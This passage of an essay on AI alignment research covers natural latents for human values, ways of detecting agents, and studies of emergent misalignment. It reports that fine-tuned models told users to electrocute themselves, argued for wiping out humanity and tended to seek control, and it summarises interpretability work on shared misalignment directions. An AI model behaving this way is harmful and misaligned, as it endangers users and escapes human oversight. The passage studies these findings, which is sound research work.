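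This argument gives reason to expect a system to represent values only in as much detail as prediction needs. While the woman's income stays the same, her habit predicts her meals as well as her values do. Separating the two helps more with prediction when a system is trained on people in many different circumstances, but prediction still doesn't require the system to adopt the values it represents.

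Another objection is that a person's values may not be a single thing to represent. People often act against the values they profess. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that when someone names kale salad as their favourite food, he suspects they are trying to impress people. If they would say "kale" no matter which food they liked, their answers and their meals share no information, and the only natural latent over the two is a constant.

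When a critic raised this objection, Bushnaq replied that a good predictor would represent professed values as well, because people use them to understand themselves, which affects what they do. He added that knowing what people are trying and failing to express helps with prediction, just as knowing the right answer to a sum helps someone predict students' mistakes. The critic agreed that a superintelligence would understand all this, but argued that neither people's actions nor their stated ideals form a coherent guide to circumstances very different from today's, even for one person.

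In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that a group need not behave like one agent with fixed preferences, even if it is an ideal financial market where nobody can make a guaranteed profit. Suppose a market has just two traders, 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. One trader always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and the other does the opposite. If they are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If the first trader has five-sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. So the market's preferences between the same shares depend on who is rich, which depends on earlier trades.

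"What humanity wants" could similarly depend on who has influence. An AI system might then need several latents for values, or one that includes the distribution of power. Some values may still have a counterpart, since people who disagree about taxes can have almost the same concept of pain.

### Detecting an agent

Wentworth's interest in abstraction began partly with the question of how to recognise an agent. His example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar by tracking whether the concentration is rising. If it is rising, the bacterium keeps swimming. If it is falling, the bacterium stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists talk about the bacterium's goals and its model of the world, but their equations describe chemical reactions with feedback. He knew of no way to derive the goals from the equations, and researchers face the same difficulty when they try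 to find a network's goals in its activations.

The conditions on natural latents don't seem to be enough to identify a goal. Suppose we release a bacterium twice from different points in a dish and observe the two paths. Both end at the sugar, so the destination is redundant over the paths, and it may also mediate between them. The same is true of a marble released twice from the rim of a bowl. The shared latent in each case is the endpoint, which can be a goal or simply the lowest point.

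The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical test, under which we may treat something as an agent if we can predict it well by assuming that it has beliefs and desires. Whether something counts as an agent may then depend on how else the observer could predict it. For example, if we could easily calculate all the chemistry of a bacterium, we would have little reason to assume it has desires.

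In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind defined agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an ordinary thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But an engineer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

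The same question arises for a trained network. If the company swapped the truck's brake and accelerator, the finished network might keep driving as before, while further training would produce one that drove correctly. Whether the model is an agent then depends on whether we include its training in the system. Unlike the test with two paths, this definition distinguishes the marble from a person, because a marble doesn't change its behaviour to reach the bottom of the bowl when something blocks its way. But to apply the definition, researchers have to know how the system would respond to changes that may never have happened. The definition also doesn't specify where in the network to find the goal.

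### Emergent misalignment

Language models provide some evidence that networks have a compact distinction between good and bad conduct. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many other models.

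To see why a shared internal variable would have this effect, suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers in each subject is the sum of a general number and a number specific to that subject, all starting at 0. Training on code raises the total for code to 1 by increasing both numbers equally, so each ends at 0.5. The tendency in every other subject therefore also rises to 0.5. Without the general number, the other subjects would stay at 0.

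Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in the activations of separately fine-tuned models, and suppressed the bad behaviour in one model with a direction from another. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for components that such models share. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. For each copy, they subtracted the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. They then ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between words, by how strongly each pushed the activations in the resulting direction.

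Three heads ranked in the top five for every copy. If the rankings had been random, the chance of even one such head would have been less than one in a thousand. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model and counted misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
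| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the shared heads' outputs between copies, which recovered, on average, 59% to 119% of the original effect on which answers the model preferred. This is good evidence for a shared mechanism within one model. But the experiment used only nine test questions, and the answers that defined the directions all came from the medical copy. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that the directions may partly reflect content or style.

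Emergent misalignment seems to leave at least one related concept in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, whose misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial data. Its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the misaligned model with an honesty direction found before the harmful training raised the honesty score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, and reduced misaligned answers to 24.2% or 20.8%. The old direction still worked, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained.

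These results fit a mechanism that Wentworth described in *Alignment By Default*. He suggested that the easiest way for a system to learn from rough data about what people want might be to reuse a representation of human values that it already had. The data would have to be good enough to favour that representation, but too poor for the system to model how people had collected it. He put the chance of alignment by this route at 10–20%, assuming the representation exists. Emergent misalignment may be the same kind of reuse with the opposite result, because training on a narrow task changes an existing general tendency.

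The model's distinction between good and bad may still differ from the human one. Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which harmless material, including statements of aesthetic preference and scatological answers, produced emergent misalignment. People may find toilet humour tasteless, but they don't take it as a sign of wanting to harm anyone.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, as a good–bad distinction would predict. But the most upvoted answers also caused broad misalignment, possibly because further training makes a model forget some of its safety training. If so, the shared direction might separate behavior the developer trained into the model from other behavior. This distinction often coincides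 with good and bad because developers train models to behave well.

A single distinction between aligned and misaligned models may also be too simple. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 training datasets on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours increased. Domingues and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice mostly gave harmful recommendations. A yes-or-no latent for "misaligned" would therefore fail to mediate between these behaviours, because even among models known to be misaligned, seeing one behaviour would still help us predict another.

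Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character the model learned from human writing. Others think the model infers a harmful intention from the examples, or that something about the training process makes broad changes easier than narrow ones. According to Domingues and colleagues, nobody can yet test these accounts against one another, because each is based on different data, models and training methods.

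Researchers could test whether a model has learned the human distinction or a different one by using examples that the two would classify differently. For instance, they could train one copy of a model on rude but helpful advice and another on polite but harmful advice. If the model's distinction is close to ours, only the second copy should become dangerous in other subjects. If both do, the direction that researchers have been calling misalignment also includes rudeness.
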